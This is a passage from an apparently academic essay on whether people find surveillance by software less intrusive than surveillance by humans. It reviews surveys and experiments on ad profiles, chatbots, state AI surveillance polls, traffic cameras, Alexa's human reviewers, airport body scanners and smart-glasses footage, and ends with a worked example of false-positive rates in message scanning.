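The Google study, a chapter of Zhang's doctoral thesis *Feeling watched* (2026), first appeared as an article by Zhang and four colleagues in 2025. In February 2024, 685 British adults opened the page where Google lists the interests and personal characteristics it has inferred about them for advertising. Only 15.6% had visited the page before. Participants rated how well the profile reflected them, how far they felt Google was watching them, and how likely they were to change their advertising settings.

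People's answers about feeling watched by Google averaged 4.07 out of 7, near the middle of the scale. The questions asked whether Google seemed to be "looking over my shoulder" and entering their private space, so people were willing to describe a profiling program in terms that fit a human snoop. The more accurate people thought their profile was, the more watched they felt (a standardised coefficient of 0.31, where 0 means no relationship and 1 would be very strong). The profile's actual accuracy was more weakly related to feeling watched, with coefficients of 0.11 for personal characteristics and 0.14 for interests. On average, Google got only 42% of the personal characteristics right.

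The effect on what people planned to do was weaker than these figures suggest. People who felt more watched were more inclined to change their settings (0.32), but also slightly more inclined to think that protecting their data was pointless (0.09). Among people who felt equally watched, those who found the profile more accurate were less inclined to change anything, perhaps because they trusted Google to give them a good service. The two tendencies almost exactly cancelled out, so overall an accurate profile had no relationship with the intention to change settings.

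The study did not compare Google with a human watcher. It also had no group of people who didn't see their Google profiles, so it can't show that the profiles caused these feelings. No one checked whether participants later changed their settings. The sample also excluded about a quarter of the people screened, because they had already turned off personalised advertising and had no profile to look at.

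### Learning that a chat is stored

Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025), in *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*, varied what a chatbot told people about its memory. One version introduced itself as a friendly stranger that would not remember the conversation. The other was a companion that would remember what people shared and get to know them. Participants chatted on two days, once about hobbies and once about matters such as loneliness and broken relationships.

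When the emotional conversation came first, people felt more comfortable with the chatbot that promised to forget. When they talked about hobbies first, the difference in comfort was no longer significant, and people enjoyed the companion more. Keeping a record therefore seems to put people off most when they have not yet got used to the chatbot.

Cox and colleagues logged every message in both groups to fix technical problems and count words, though they did not read the contents and an ethics board had approved the study. Since storage was the same in both groups, people's comfort depended on what they were promised about it.

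Other studies have looked at people who learn more about where their words go. In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), researchers added a privacy panel to a chatbot. Seven participants said the panel made them think more about privacy and become more cautious. One had begun removing or faking private details before sending a prompt. Participants reported this just after the experience, so their statements don't show how long the caution lasted.

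*Don't Look, But I Know You Do* (2026) is about people who share a chatbot account and can read one another's chats. Knowing this, some changed their tone or avoided sensitive subjects before writing anything. Others deliberately left messages to influence what people thought of them. Some opened separate free accounts for a few private conversations. A separate account hides a question from colleagues but not from the company that runs the chatbot. These users were guarding against people they knew, as someone who fears embarrassment would.

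### More comfort, more exposure

If people relax before a machine, whoever runs it may learn more about them. The philosopher Cotton compares chatbots to a maid who notices lipstick on her employer's collar because he doesn't see her as an equal he needs to hide it from. What the maid learns usually stays local, as gossip, whereas chatbot companies collect such details from millions of people.

Whether telling a machine more counts as greater exposure depends on the account of privacy. Suppose a patient would tell a nurse four embarrassing facts but would tell a chatbot six, and there is a one in ten chance that somebody reads the chat. The nurse learns four facts, while the expected number learned from the chat is 0.6. On the access account, the patient is better protected with the chatbot, and would be worse off only if the chance of a reader exceeded two in three. On the control account,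 she is worse off with the chatbot even if nobody reads the chat, because she has given up control of six facts instead of four.

The access account is less reassuring than this sum suggests, for two reasons. First, many people would not otherwise have told a nurse. Some participants in the health coaching study told the system things they wouldn't have troubled their friends with, and for somebody who would have told no one, any chance that a person will read the chat increases their exposure. Second, many people can read a chat over many years, whereas a nurse forgets. Register and colleagues, who call such systems "a wolf in sheep's clothing", point out that AI agents can store and analyse what people tell them indefinitely, and that the companies behind them may have access to it.

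The interviews with Ellie give the clearest evidence that people can feel more comfortable while being more exposed. Some participants believed that only software was listening, when a hidden person was operating her and listening throughout. They were no more guarded than people who really were alone with the software. Abrams notes that a human researcher also analysed the videos afterwards. Users who were told that the chatbot would forget their messages also based their comfort on a false statement, but theirs is a milder case because nobody read the messages.

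The inference holds only if people reveal more to the machine, and the evidence for that is strongest when they choose what to say and mainly fear embarrassment. The comparison of a human, a robot and a voice agent found no difference in the topics people raised. If people fear punishment, or expect a program to misread them, they may reveal less, as with the student who sat through exams like a mannequin because software was watching. A secret police force would probably learn less about dissent from a chatbot that everybody knew it ran than from one that people thought was a harmless confidant.

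Greater candour can also be good for the person. Ellie was meant to help identify depression and other mental health problems, and a patient who hides symptoms may get the wrong treatment. In that setting, the patient wants the clinic to learn more, and the concern is who else can see the answers. Saha suggests building AI systems that people can train and store locally, disconnected from the cloud. This would be one way to provide the "accessless" therapy that Register and colleagues describe.

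## What the public says about machine surveillance by the state

A preference for monitoring by machines at work may not carry over to the police. Some of the workplace experiments found that algorithms lost their appeal when the employer used the results to judge people, and police forces and intelligence agencies collect data largely to find wrongdoers. A state can also search, fine and imprison people, and few of them can leave, whereas an employee who hates her company's monitoring can look for another job and usually risks dismissal at worst.

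The survey that best fits the intuition that people mind machines less than human watchers is about internet companies. Tokson (2011), in *Automation and the Fourth Amendment*, pointed out that automated equipment normally handles the emails, searches and browsing histories that people expose to online service providers, and no employee looks at them. From a survey of internet users and other evidence of how they behave, he concluded that they "sharply distinguish between disclosure to humans and disclosure to automated systems", and argued that American courts should therefore do the same.

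Tokson's finding supports the intuition in the setting where it is easiest to accept. A provider's software handles a message because the user wants it delivered, like the phone company's billing computer in Müller's example. Someone may be comfortable with that software and still object to a police program that searches the same message for evidence against her. The survey also predates the Snowden revelations and software that can summarise a mailbox.

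### Intelligence agencies and the police

*UK Public Attitudes to National Security Data Processing* (Powell, Oswald and Janjeva, 2025), a later British study, examined how intrusive people find it when a state agency's software processes their data and when its staff do. Savanta, which describes the poll in *Perceptions of Automated Data Sharing for National Security* (2025), interviewed 3,035 adults online between 31 October and 25 November 2024, weighted to represent the UK, and a separate sample of 519 people aged 18 to 24. The researchers also convened a panel of 33 citizens.

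Powell and her co-authors concluded that people do not regard processing by software as "inherently less intrusive" than processing by staff. This is the most direct evidence on whether the intuition extends to intelligence agencies, and suggests that it mostly doesn't. People may still find a particular automated search less intrusive than a particular human one, and the conclusion doesn't imply that they find software more intrusive.

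Among the same people, more supported than opposed a national security agency processing data, even sensitive data such as identifiable medical records, according to Computer Weekly's *AI in national security raises proportionality and privacy concerns* (2025). Support was slightly lower for regional police forces. People did not think automation made the processing less intrusive, so they probably supported it for some other reason, such as its purpose. They opposed agencies sharing personal data with political parties or companies, and only one in ten supported the use of data for predictive tools.

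Marion Oswald, who co-wrote the study, told the same event that collecting data without consent will always be intrusive, even if the analysis is automated and no one sees the data. This is her own view rather than a poll result, and it is close to the control account.

In an online experiment, Hobson, Yesberg and colleagues (*Artificial fairness?*, 2021) described policing decisions to people and said that either an officer or an algorithm had made them. People thought the decisions were less fair and less appropriate when told an algorithm had made them.

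This result concerns the last stage of monitoring, when the police act, and is only weak evidence of what people think about collection or analysis. Someone could consistently want software to go through her travel records and an officer to decide whether to stop her at the airport. Officials often promise this combination. But in Nikolova's factory study, adding a human supervisor to the AI did not improve people's view of the monitoring, so the combination may not satisfy everyone.

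CENTRIC's *Citizen Consultation* (2025) found that 61.3% of respondents supported police use of AI in general. It also found that 64.0% thought AI enhanced police capabilities, while 12.4% thought it undermined them. CENTRIC, a research centre at Sheffield Hallam University, surveyed 10,114 people online across the four nations of the UK between April and June 2025, including some aged 14 to 18.

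People were much less keen to supply the data. According to Sheffield Hallam University, 39.6% would be unwilling to contribute personal data to train police AI and only 9.3% would be very willing. Views also varied widely across the 32 uses of AI that the survey described. "Police use of AI" can mean transcribing an interview or scanning a crowd, so the 61.3% doesn't measure support for surveillance. One of the main worries was that the police would blame the AI for errors. Someone with this worry may want a person in the system so that someone can be held responsible, which is a separate concern from privacy.

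### Road cameras in three regions

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Eyes on the Road*, compared three kinds of traffic camera. They received 720 responses to an online questionnaire and analysed 601, from 197 people in China, 201 in Europe and 203 in the United States. Most of those they left out had answered too quickly or not finished. Each person read about all three systems, in varying order:

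- *Conventional:* operators watch the footage, and if they detect an accident, they notify the people who deal with it.
- *AI-enhanced:* software analyses the footage, recognises accidents and violations of traffic rules, and identifies information about the vehicles and pedestrians. Security officers then act on what it provides.
- *AI-enhanced with public shaming:* the software also uses facial recognition to identify violators and shows their faces, names and ID details on roadside screens.

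For each system, participants rated how much they agreed with statements such as "I like this system" and "Such systems should be illegal". Agreeing with negative statements lowered the system's acceptance score. The averages below are adjusted for age and gender, and 4 is the midpoint of the scale.

| Acceptance (out of 7) | China | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 4.99 | 4.93 | 4.86 |
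| AI-enhanced | 5.04 | 4.00 | 3.74 |
| AI-enhanced with public shaming | 4.77 | 3.01 | 3.18 |

People in the three regions rated ordinary cameras almost the same. Adding AI lowered ratings by about a point in Europe and slightly more in the United States, and made no significant difference in China. Europeans and Americans also thought the AI cameras were riskier (4.88 and 4.98, against 4.12 in both regions for ordinary cameras) and less transparent. They rated the AI cameras lower for improving road safety (4.18 and 4.08, against 4.49 and 4.58 for ordinary cameras).

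The table doesn't establish that Westerners prefer a human watcher to a machine, because the first and second systems differ in several ways. The operators look for accidents, while the software looks for both accidents and offences. The software also identifies people, and the description of the operators doesn't mention identification. Human review remains, since officers receive what the software finds. In all three systems, a server keeps the footage for a time, and someone can look at it later.

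A driver who sometimes checks her phone at a red light could therefore prefer the operators to the software because they will miss her. She would object just as much to an operator who caught her every time. To isolate the effect of who is watching, the researchers would need both the software and the operators to look only for accidents and identify nobody.

Still, the experiment is evidence against one simple version of the intuition, that people are greatly relieved when software rather than an operator watches the road. Such relief should have offset some of their dislike of the extra enforcement, but in Europe and the United States any relief was too small to prevent a large fall in acceptance.

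### Who runs the system

Wang and colleagues attribute the Chinese results to China's culture, which they regard as more collectivist, and to people's familiarity with AI in uses from payments to policing. Trust in the authorities is another possible explanation. In *Facial Recognition* (2020), a survey of four countries, 7% of Chinese respondents trusted their government very little or not at all, compared with 37% in Germany, 40% in the United States and 48% in the UK.

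Fear of crime looks like a poorer explanation. In the same survey, 59% of Chinese respondents were worried about crime, compared with 67% in Germany and 74% in both the UK and the United States. If worry about crime drove acceptance of cameras, Americans should be keener on them than the Chinese.

The Chinese figures may overstate acceptance, because people who suspect that the state can see their answers have good reason to say that they trust it and like its cameras. Wang and colleagues also recruited people online and through personal contacts, so their samples may not represent any of the three populations. People in China probably are more accepting, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

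In the United States, acceptance seems to depend partly on which party is in power. Liu and Lee surveyed 356 American internet users for *Acceptance and self-protection in government, commercial, and interpersonal surveillance contexts*, which received ethical approval in September 2021, when Joe Biden was president. Conservatives accepted surveillance less than liberals did, and the gap was widest for surveillance by the government. Liu and Lee cite Joseph Turow and colleagues, who found in 2018, during Donald Trump's first term, that conservative Republicans were more receptive to surveillance than liberal Democrats. In February 2026, with Trump back in office, 48% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats were very concerned about the government using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, according to Morning Consult's *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance*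 (2026).

The three surveys used different questions and samples, and Liu and Lee's participants came from an online marketplace for small paid tasks, so this pattern is only suggestive. If it is right, many people accept a surveillance system because of the government running it at the time, but the system will usually still be there after the next election.

Liu and Lee also asked about surveillance by companies and by other individuals. On a scale from 1 (completely do not accept) to 5 (completely accept), people rated surveillance by the government 2.41, by companies 2.49 and by individuals 2.00. The questions covered practices such as collecting someone's phone number or location, without specifying whether software or a person would do it. People were least willing to be watched by other individuals, which agrees with the workplace finding that people dislike having someone form an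 opinion of them. But they may also have other reasons to object, such as fear of what an ex-partner could do with their location.

The best predictor of acceptance was how much control people felt they had over their information. Its standardised coefficient was 0.39 for the government, 0.35 for companies and 0.44 for individuals, while general worry about privacy was not a significant predictor. This supports the control account, but it is also a reason to be wary, since an operator could raise acceptance by giving people a page of settings that changes very little. It is unclear from the survey whether feeling in control makes people accept surveillance, or whether more relaxed people report both.

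How trust affects behaviour is harder to establish. In *Under AI Watch*, Ezzeddine and Bayerl (2024) asked 30 people in Britain to use their own Facebook accounts to do eight tasks, such as commenting on or sharing a post, on three pages, one about animals, one about British politics and one about crimes in Yorkshire. The researchers repeatedly reminded participants that AI was monitoring their interactions, but had not set up any such monitoring themselves.

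The reminders made little visible difference. Participants did more on the crime page than on the politics page, and several said they had "nothing to hide" from the police. They seemed more bothered by targeted advertising and by what their friends would think. However, everyone received the reminders, so there was no comparison group. Participants were also sharing their screens and describing their thoughts aloud on a recorded call, so they had a human audience throughout, which gave them more reason to hold back than an algorithm did.

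YouGov surveyed 1,003 American citizens in June 2026 for *Privacy and Government Surveillance* (2026). A quarter said they had at some point decided against posting something or sending a message because they were concerned that the government might be monitoring it.

### Whom the state watches, and what it reads

In the same poll, acceptance depended heavily on who was monitored. YouGov asked whether it was acceptable for the American government to monitor the online activity of each group on a long list.

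| Group | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected terrorists | 75% | 11% |
| Suspected domestic extremists | 69% | 14% |
| People convicted of a crime | 59% | 22% |
| Politicians | 54% | 31% |
| People who attend protests | 34% | 51% |
| Journalists | 29% | 54% |
| US citizens | 24% | 60% |
| Pregnant women | 17% | 68% |

Approval falls by 58 percentage points from the top of this table to the bottom. Removing the human viewer from Raveendhran and Fast's workplace badge raised the share of people who liked their situation by six or seven points. The measures differ, but whether a person or a machine is watching probably matters less to public opinion than who is being watched.

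The figure for suspected terrorists can mislead because it covers only people already under suspicion. Bulk interception searches everyone's messages to find suspects, so the group it monitors is closer to the one near the bottom of the table.

The same difficulty affects opinion on private messages. YouGov asked when the government may monitor various kinds of information about a citizen:

| Type of information | Always acceptable | Only if under investigation | Never acceptable |
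|---|---|---|---|
| Public social media posts | 17% | 53% | 19% |
| Text messages | 5% | 61% | 25% |
| Emails | 6% | 59% | 26% |
| Private social media messages | 6% | 55% | 29% |
| Medical records | 6% | 36% | 45% |

About three in five people would let the government monitor the texts and emails of someone under investigation. Automated scanning of everybody's messages happens before any investigation, which follows only if the scan finds something. Of YouGov's answer options, only "always acceptable" clearly permits that, and 5 or 6% chose it. But YouGov didn't mention software in the question, and some respondents may not think of a filter as monitoring. A program that checks pictures against known images of child abuse might get much more support.

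Older European evidence covers deep packet inspection, in which network equipment automatically examines the contents of internet traffic as it passes. *Public Feeling on Privacy Security Surveillance* (2015), a review of opinion in the EU and the UK, found that people considered it less acceptable than smart CCTV or the tracking of particular people's smartphones. They were also especially concerned that security agencies abused it.

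Smart CCTV also uses software to analyse what it collects, so automation alone can't explain why people preferred it. The review attributes the difference to whether the surveillance concerns bodies or communications and whether it covers everyone or a few people. Assuring people that only a machine inspects the traffic addresses neither concern. Nearly ten years later, Powell and colleagues found a similar ranking in Britain, where people were happier for agencies to analyse public social media posts than private messages or medical data.

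### How many false alarms

Powell and colleagues found that people cared just as much about accuracy and fairness as about intrusion. This is a problem for the argument that machine observation spares privacy, because that argument addresses only intrusion. A search that no person watches can still be inaccurate, in which case either the machine acts on its mistake or a person reads about someone harmless.

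Most polls ask about accuracy in general terms, but a Finnish survey asked people to weigh security against privacy for a given number of false positives. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) describes the survey, which concerned software that screens passengers before they cross a European border. The researchers wanted to estimate the rate of false positives that Finns would consider justified to identify criminals and terrorists. One possible answer was to put identifying threats first, "even if it means more false alarms" and the police violate the privacy of innocent passengers.

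That wording places the violation at the stage of human review, as the access account does. It also makes the respondent think about a particular number, which is easier to picture than an error rate. If software screens a million harmless passengers and flags 1% of them, the police will have 10,000 innocent people to check. A respondent might find "99% of harmless passengers pass without a flag" reassuring and "10,000 false alarms" shocking, although both describe the same system.

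### American polls in 2026

In early 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over Anthropic's refusal to let the military use its model for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Pollsters quickly began asking Americans about AI surveillance, and several advocacy groups and think tanks paid for surveys.

Morning Consult interviewed 1,976 adults on 25 February for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank. It found that 54% thought AI-powered mass surveillance was too dangerous and violated privacy and civil liberties, while 30% thought it was necessary for safety. Among Republicans, the figures were 45% and 40%. Of all adults, 46% wanted the government to use AI surveillance only on specific targets and with a court warrant, and 70% agreed that monitoring Americans with AI without a warrant violates the Fourth Amendment, the US constitution's ban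 on unreasonable searches.

Other polls had similar results. Morning Consult polled 2,200 adults on 6–8 March for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for safeguards on AI. Rocco (2026), in *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons*, reports that 76% were concerned that AI tools could enable "unprecedented government surveillance of American citizens". A Data for Progress poll, which the campaign group Demand Progress released the same month, found that 66% of voters, including 52% of Republicans, thought the government should not be able to force AI companies to give it unrestricted access for analysing citizens' personal data. Some may have objected to the government forcing companies to do things, since 53% gave the same answer about military operations.

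These polls show that most Americans are worried about AI surveillance by the government, but not that AI is the reason. The questions about AI surveillance all mentioned something else people might object to, such as the government, mass monitoring or secrecy, so the answers can't separate these objections. YouGov's June poll offers a rough check, because one question asked about "collecting and analyzing Americans' phone and internet data" without mentioning AI. In response, 59% called this an unnecessary intrusion and 20% thought it justified. Opposition was at least as high as the 54% in the Morning Consult poll, where the question mentioned AI. The polls were four months apart and had different answer options, so small differences aren't meaningful, but the gap would probably be larger if AI greatly reassured or alarmed people.

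In the February poll, 79% of respondents said that the military should never use lethal force unless a human has made the final decision. The poll's surveillance questions covered danger, warrants and the constitution, but not whether a person should look at the data, so they can't show whether people also want human review of surveillance.

Many of these opinions are also new. More than half of Morning Consult's respondents (56%) had heard "not much" or "nothing at all" about the dispute that prompted the poll. In the British study of intelligence agencies, 61% said they understood the agencies' work only slightly or not at all. Powell and colleagues expect that telling people about the existing oversight would significantly increase trust. Computer Weekly adds that people became more concerned when they learned what agencies do, such as collecting facial recognition data. If both are true,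 an agency could raise or lower support by choosing what to explain first.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI* (2025), a survey of British attitudes, notes that the media cover facial recognition in policing well but pay less attention to software that assesses eligibility for welfare benefits. People have therefore had more opportunity to form a view of police cameras than of benefits software, although a mistake by either could seriously harm them.

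### Two questions, two answers

Two questions in the YouGov poll show how much wording can matter. In one, YouGov asked whether collecting and analysing Americans' phone and internet data was "justified as a way to combat terrorism and crime" or "an unnecessary intrusion into Americans' lives". In the other, it asked whether respondents would sacrifice more personal privacy "if it resulted in less crime and terrorism".

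| Question | In favour | Against | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is collecting and analysing the data justified? | 20% | 59% | 21% |
| Would you give up more privacy for less crime and terrorism? | 34% | 38% | 28% |

The same 1,003 people answered both questions. Opponents of surveillance lead by 39 points on the first question and by four on the second, a gap within the poll's margin of error. Depending on which question it cited, a newspaper could accurately report that Americans reject surveillance by three to one or that they are evenly divided.

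The most important difference is probably the word "resulted". People answering the second question have to assume that giving up privacy works. Those answering the first can doubt it, and anyone who does will naturally choose "unnecessary". The first question also describes something the government does to Americans, while the second describes a sacrifice the respondent chooses to make. Officials who want to expand a programme have an obvious reason to prefer the second kind of question, but its answer is only relevant if the programme reduces crime.

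The poll's answers on facial recognition show a similar shift. Only 26% thought it was never acceptable for the government to use the technology to monitor a citizen's face in public, and 52% would allow it when the person is under investigation. Yet 43% supported banning law enforcement agencies from using facial recognition, while 35% opposed a ban. So at least one respondent in six supported the ban without saying that the practice was never acceptable. Some may have accepted it in principle but not trusted the police to keep to the conditions.

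Survey questions about who is watching are even vaguer. When YouGov asked whether the government was currently monitoring citizens' emails, 25% believed that it was monitoring theirs, 29% believed that it was monitoring other people's but not their own, and 30% were not sure. Respondents who pictured an officer reading their mail would have given the same answer as those who pictured a filter looking for keywords.

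## Whether it is true that no human sees the data

Most large surveillance systems involve people as well as software. Operators employ people to train the software and check its work, and outsiders sometimes get access to the data that operators store. Someone who tells a pollster that she doesn't mind a filter going through her email probably assumes that only the filter is involved.

### Where people come in

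People often see the data before the software works, because a program learns to recognise a car or a spoken command from examples that somebody has labelled. Customers' recordings make good examples. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, alleged that Amazon's doorbell camera company, Ring, hid this kind of review from its customers and let reviewers abuse their access to the videos.

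Once the software is running, staff compare samples of its output with what customers said or did. Engineers may also have to open real messages to find a fault, and Google lists this as an exception to its promise about Gmail. These checks are usually not prompted by suspicion, so anyone's data can come up.

Items that stand out are flagged and reach a person. OpenAI said in August 2025 that when its systems detect ChatGPT users planning to harm others, a small team reads the conversations and may refer them to the police. Users also flag items. When someone reports a violent video on Facebook or Instagram, the reviewer may be in Nairobi, according to *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026). If software closes an account by mistake, the owner may get it back only by appealing and asking someone to look at material she would rather nobody saw.

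Stored data can also reach people the operator never meant to give access. In May 2025, a judge in the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted. According to the FTC, hackers took control of Ring customers' accounts, cameras and videos. Once the operator has deleted a recording, it is safe from both courts and hackers, which limits on staff access can't guarantee.

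### The people listening to Alexa

In April 2019, Bloomberg reported that Amazon employed thousands of people to help improve Alexa, the voice assistant in its Echo smart speakers, partly by listening to recordings of customers. The story, carried by Arkansas Online (2019), drew on interviews with seven people who had worked on the programme. The reviewers, some of them contractors, worked in places from Boston to Bucharest. They transcribed and annotated recordings from homes and offices, and Amazon fed the results back into the software.

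Two reviewers in Bucharest said each person got through as many as 1,000 clips in a nine-hour shift, or one every 32 seconds. Most were dull, but reviewers also heard a woman singing off key in the shower and a child screaming for help, and two believed they had heard a sexual assault. They shared amusing clips in an internal chat room, and sometimes upsetting ones to relieve the stress. Two employees in Romania had asked what to do about distressing clips, and said they were told it wasn't Amazon's job to interfere.

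Some of these recordings were made by accident. An Echo is supposed to store audio only after someone says its wake word or presses a button, but the software can mistake the French *avec sa* for "Alexa". Reviewers had to transcribe these recordings too, as many as 100 a day each. In *Privacy Attitudes of Smart Speaker Users*, Malkin, Deatrick and colleagues (2019) asked 116 owners of Amazon and Google speakers about randomly chosen recordings from their own devices. They found that a similar proportion, more than 10%, were unintentional.

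Malkin and colleagues ran their survey in February 2019, before the public knew about the reviewers. They asked owners how acceptable it would be for a computer program, and for a human employee, to use each recording for quality control. Owners rated use by a program unacceptable for 15.3% of the recordings and use by a human unacceptable for 31.3%.

This comparison is one of the cleanest tests of the intuition that people mind observation by machines less than by other people, because the recording, the company and the purpose were the same in both questions. The intuition has limits, since owners did not call human review unacceptable for about two thirds of the recordings, many of which were requests for music or commands to change the volume. The sample excluded people too wary to own a smart speaker or to install the browser extension that the survey required.

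Amazon told Bloomberg that it annotated only "an extremely small sample" of recordings. A small sample can still be a lot of listening, since 2,000 reviewers working at full speed would hear two million clips a day. Amazon also said that reviewers had no direct access to information that could identify a customer, but a screenshot Bloomberg obtained showed an account number, the customer's first name and the device's serial number alongside the recordings. Two weeks later, according to an update to *Amazon Workers Are Listening to What You Tell Alexa* (Price, 2019), Bloomberg reported that team members who could see customers' coordinates could easily look up the customers' home addresses.

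Other companies had human reviewers too, and several changed their practices that summer. Apple suspended its programme in August and moved to an opt-in system that used only its own employees, according to Fortune (2019). Facebook paused its review, and Google promised to collect less audio and tell users more about how it used recordings. Amazon let customers opt out and told VentureBeat that it excluded the recordings of those who did from manual review. It had considered opting everyone out automatically but decided that human review was "critically important to making Alexa better", according to a summary by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

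The choice between Apple's approach and Amazon's matters most for people who never open their settings, because someone at Amazon may still listen to them while nobody at Apple does. There are probably many such people. In the survey by Malkin and colleagues, 56% of owners didn't know that the company had a page where they could see their recordings.

People other than the reviewers could also listen to Alexa recordings. Between August 2018 and September 2019, 30,000 Amazon employees had access to them, and about half had no business need for it, according to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023). The complaint also alleges that until mid-2019 Amazon kept the transcripts of recordings that customers had deleted. When a customer pressed "delete recording", both the audio and the text disappeared from the screen, so customers had good reason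 to think that both were gone. Amazon settled the case under an order that included a $25 million penalty.

### Airport body scanners

Airport security is a clear case of software replacing a human viewer. In 2008, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at American airports, began installing scanners that could see through clothing. An officer in another room, who did not see the passenger, looked at an image of the passenger's body, while the officer at the checkpoint never saw the image. The TSA also blurred the images and deleted each one after clearing the passenger, according to its account in International Airport Review's *The role of imaging technology*.

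In February 2011, the TSA began testing software that examines the scans. Officers see the same generic outline for every passenger, with a box wherever the software finds something unusual. Congress made the software compulsory in 2012, and every scanner had it by May 2013, according to the TSA's final rule on the scanners (2016). The TSA withdrew its other type of scanner, which used X-rays, as part of the change.

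Most polls found support for the scanners even while officers were viewing the images. Gallup interviewed 542 regular air travellers in January 2010, days after a man tried to blow up an airliner with explosives hidden in his underwear. *In U.S., Air Travelers Take Body Scans in Stride* reports that 78% approved of the scans after being told that screeners in a private room would see a "graphic image" of the body under the clothes. 70% said a pat-down by an officer would make them more uncomfortable than the scan, and 22% said the scan would be worse.

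Opinion was more divided in November 2010, when the TSA's new and more intrusive pat-downs were in the news. The ABC News/Washington Post poll found 64% in favour of the scanners. *Poll*, an analysis for CBS News by Dutton, De Pinto and colleagues, reported 76% support, down from 81% three weeks earlier. EPIC's *Majority of Americans Now Oppose Body Scanners and TSA Pat Downs* (2010) cited a Zogby poll in which 61% opposed "full body scans and TSA pat downs", but that question combined two procedures that the other polls had asked about separately.

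People were less relaxed when asked about their own bodies. In YouGov's *Few Adults Support Enhanced Pat Downs* (2010), 55% said they were uncomfortable with being scanned. A week later, YouGov asked a new group after showing them a photo of the kind of image officers saw, and 60% said they were uncomfortable. Seeing the image seems to have made only a small difference.

No pollster appears to have repeated any of these questions after the generic outline arrived, so it is unclear how much the change reassured people. The nearest evidence is the TSA's report that about 1% of passengers chose a pat-down over the scanner between 2009 and 2013. That average covers both the old and the new scanners, so it can't show whether the rate changed. The low rate may not reflect acceptance either, since passengers who hated having officers look at them may also have hated having officers touch them. A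 privacy group argued similarly in its comments on the rule that people may choose the scanner without supporting it, because it is faster and less invasive than a pat-down.

The software also addressed only the privacy objection to the scanners. In a poll by Thomson Reuters and NPR, 22.6% gave radiation as a reason for resisting them and 17.1% gave privacy, according to International Business Times' *One in Four Americans Oppose Full Body Scan at Airport Security*.

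The American Civil Liberties Union had campaigned against the old images, and its analyst Jay Stanley welcomed the new software as a significant improvement for privacy. But in *TSA Scanners Start Moving From Naked Bodies to Stick-Figure Outlines* (Stanley, 2011), he pointed out that officers still have to investigate any box on the outline, usually with a pat-down. Passengers with colostomy bags or prosthetic breasts may set off the software on every trip, and an officer then touches what they would most like to keep private. Stanley added that the software could lead to more pat-downs if it raised more alarms than human viewers had.

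Passengers can check part of the TSA's promise because they and the officer see the same outline on the machine, but they can't check what the machine stores. Stanley wrote that the scanners were designed to store the raw images even if they didn't display them, whereas the TSA said that the machines in airports could not store or print any. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) had to sue the TSA for documents about the software. Since December 2015, the TSA has been able to require some passengers to go through the scanner instead of choosing a pat-down (Reason, 2015).

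### Video from smart glasses

Meta sells Ray-Ban glasses that can take photos, record video and answer questions about what the wearer is looking at. In late February 2026, Swedish journalists reported that workers at a Meta subcontractor in Kenya had been examining clips from customers' glasses to help develop AI tools. The workers saw people using the toilet, undressing and having sex, according to *De sitter og gransker dypt intimt datamateriale* (Nag, 2026), a Norwegian article about the journalist Julia Lindblom and her findings.

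Images reach contractors when the wearer sends them to Meta AI, the company's assistant, according to Gizchina's *Ray-Ban Meta Glasses Have a SERIOUS Privacy Problem You Should Know About* (2026), which draws on a Guardian investigation. A wearer who asks the assistant to identify a plant probably thinks that only a machine will see the picture, but a person may see it because she sent it to the assistant.

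Customers sued Meta in the United States over its smart glasses, and on 31 August 2026 they widened their class action to include people who had never worn the glasses but whom a wearer had allegedly recorded. The plaintiffs allege that Meta passed video to Sama, a contractor in Nairobi, according to *Meta glasses lawsuit now covers people who never wore them* (The News International, 2026). *Meta Hit With Sweeping New Claims* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports their claim that Meta violated the privacy of "millions" of bystanders. By November, senators were asking whether images of strangers were being used to train AI, according to *Smart glasses may be feeding your face to AI* (Komando, 2026).

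The claims in the lawsuit are still allegations, but whatever the court decides, bystanders have less control than Alexa customers, who can change a setting. A man filmed in a changing room by a stranger's glasses has no account with Meta, no setting to change and usually no idea that the recording exists.

Reviewers may know the people they see. Sama also used to do most of Facebook's content moderation for Africa, and *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) describes a moderator there who saw his friends' faces in the material after a few weeks on the job. Companies need moderators who speak the users' languages, so they may hire people from the same communities. A reviewer in Nairobi is much less likely to recognise somebody in a video from Stockholm, but on the access account, the person in the video loses privacy even to a stranger.

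### A billion messages a day

The reviewers at Amazon and Sama looked at samples. If software instead searches every message for something rare, the number of innocent messages that people read depends mainly on the false positive rate. Suppose a service scans a billion messages a day, of which 1,000 are criminal. The software detects 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest.

- Correct flags: 90% of 1,000 is 900.
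- Wrong flags: 0.1% of 999,999,000 is 999,999.
- Share of flags that are correct: 900 out of 1,000,899, or about one in 1,100.
- Staff needed, at 500 reviews per person per day: about 2,000.

About 99.9% of the software's flags are wrong, even though it is right about 99.9% of innocent messages. A reviewer would have just under a minute for each flagged message and would see a criminal one roughly every two days. People's attention tends to lapse in work like this, so reviewers would probably miss some of the 900 criminal messages.

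If 50 million people send the billion messages, each sends 20 a day, or 7,300 a year. On average, staff would read about seven innocent messages from each user every year.

Changing the false positive rate has a large effect:

| False positive rate | Wrong flags a day | Share of flags that are correct | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000,000 | 1 in 11,000 | 20,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,100 | 2,000 |
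| 0.01% | 100,000 | 1 in 112 | 200 |
| 0.001% | 10,000 | 1 in 12 | 22 |
| 0.0001% | 1,000 | 1 in 2 | 4 |

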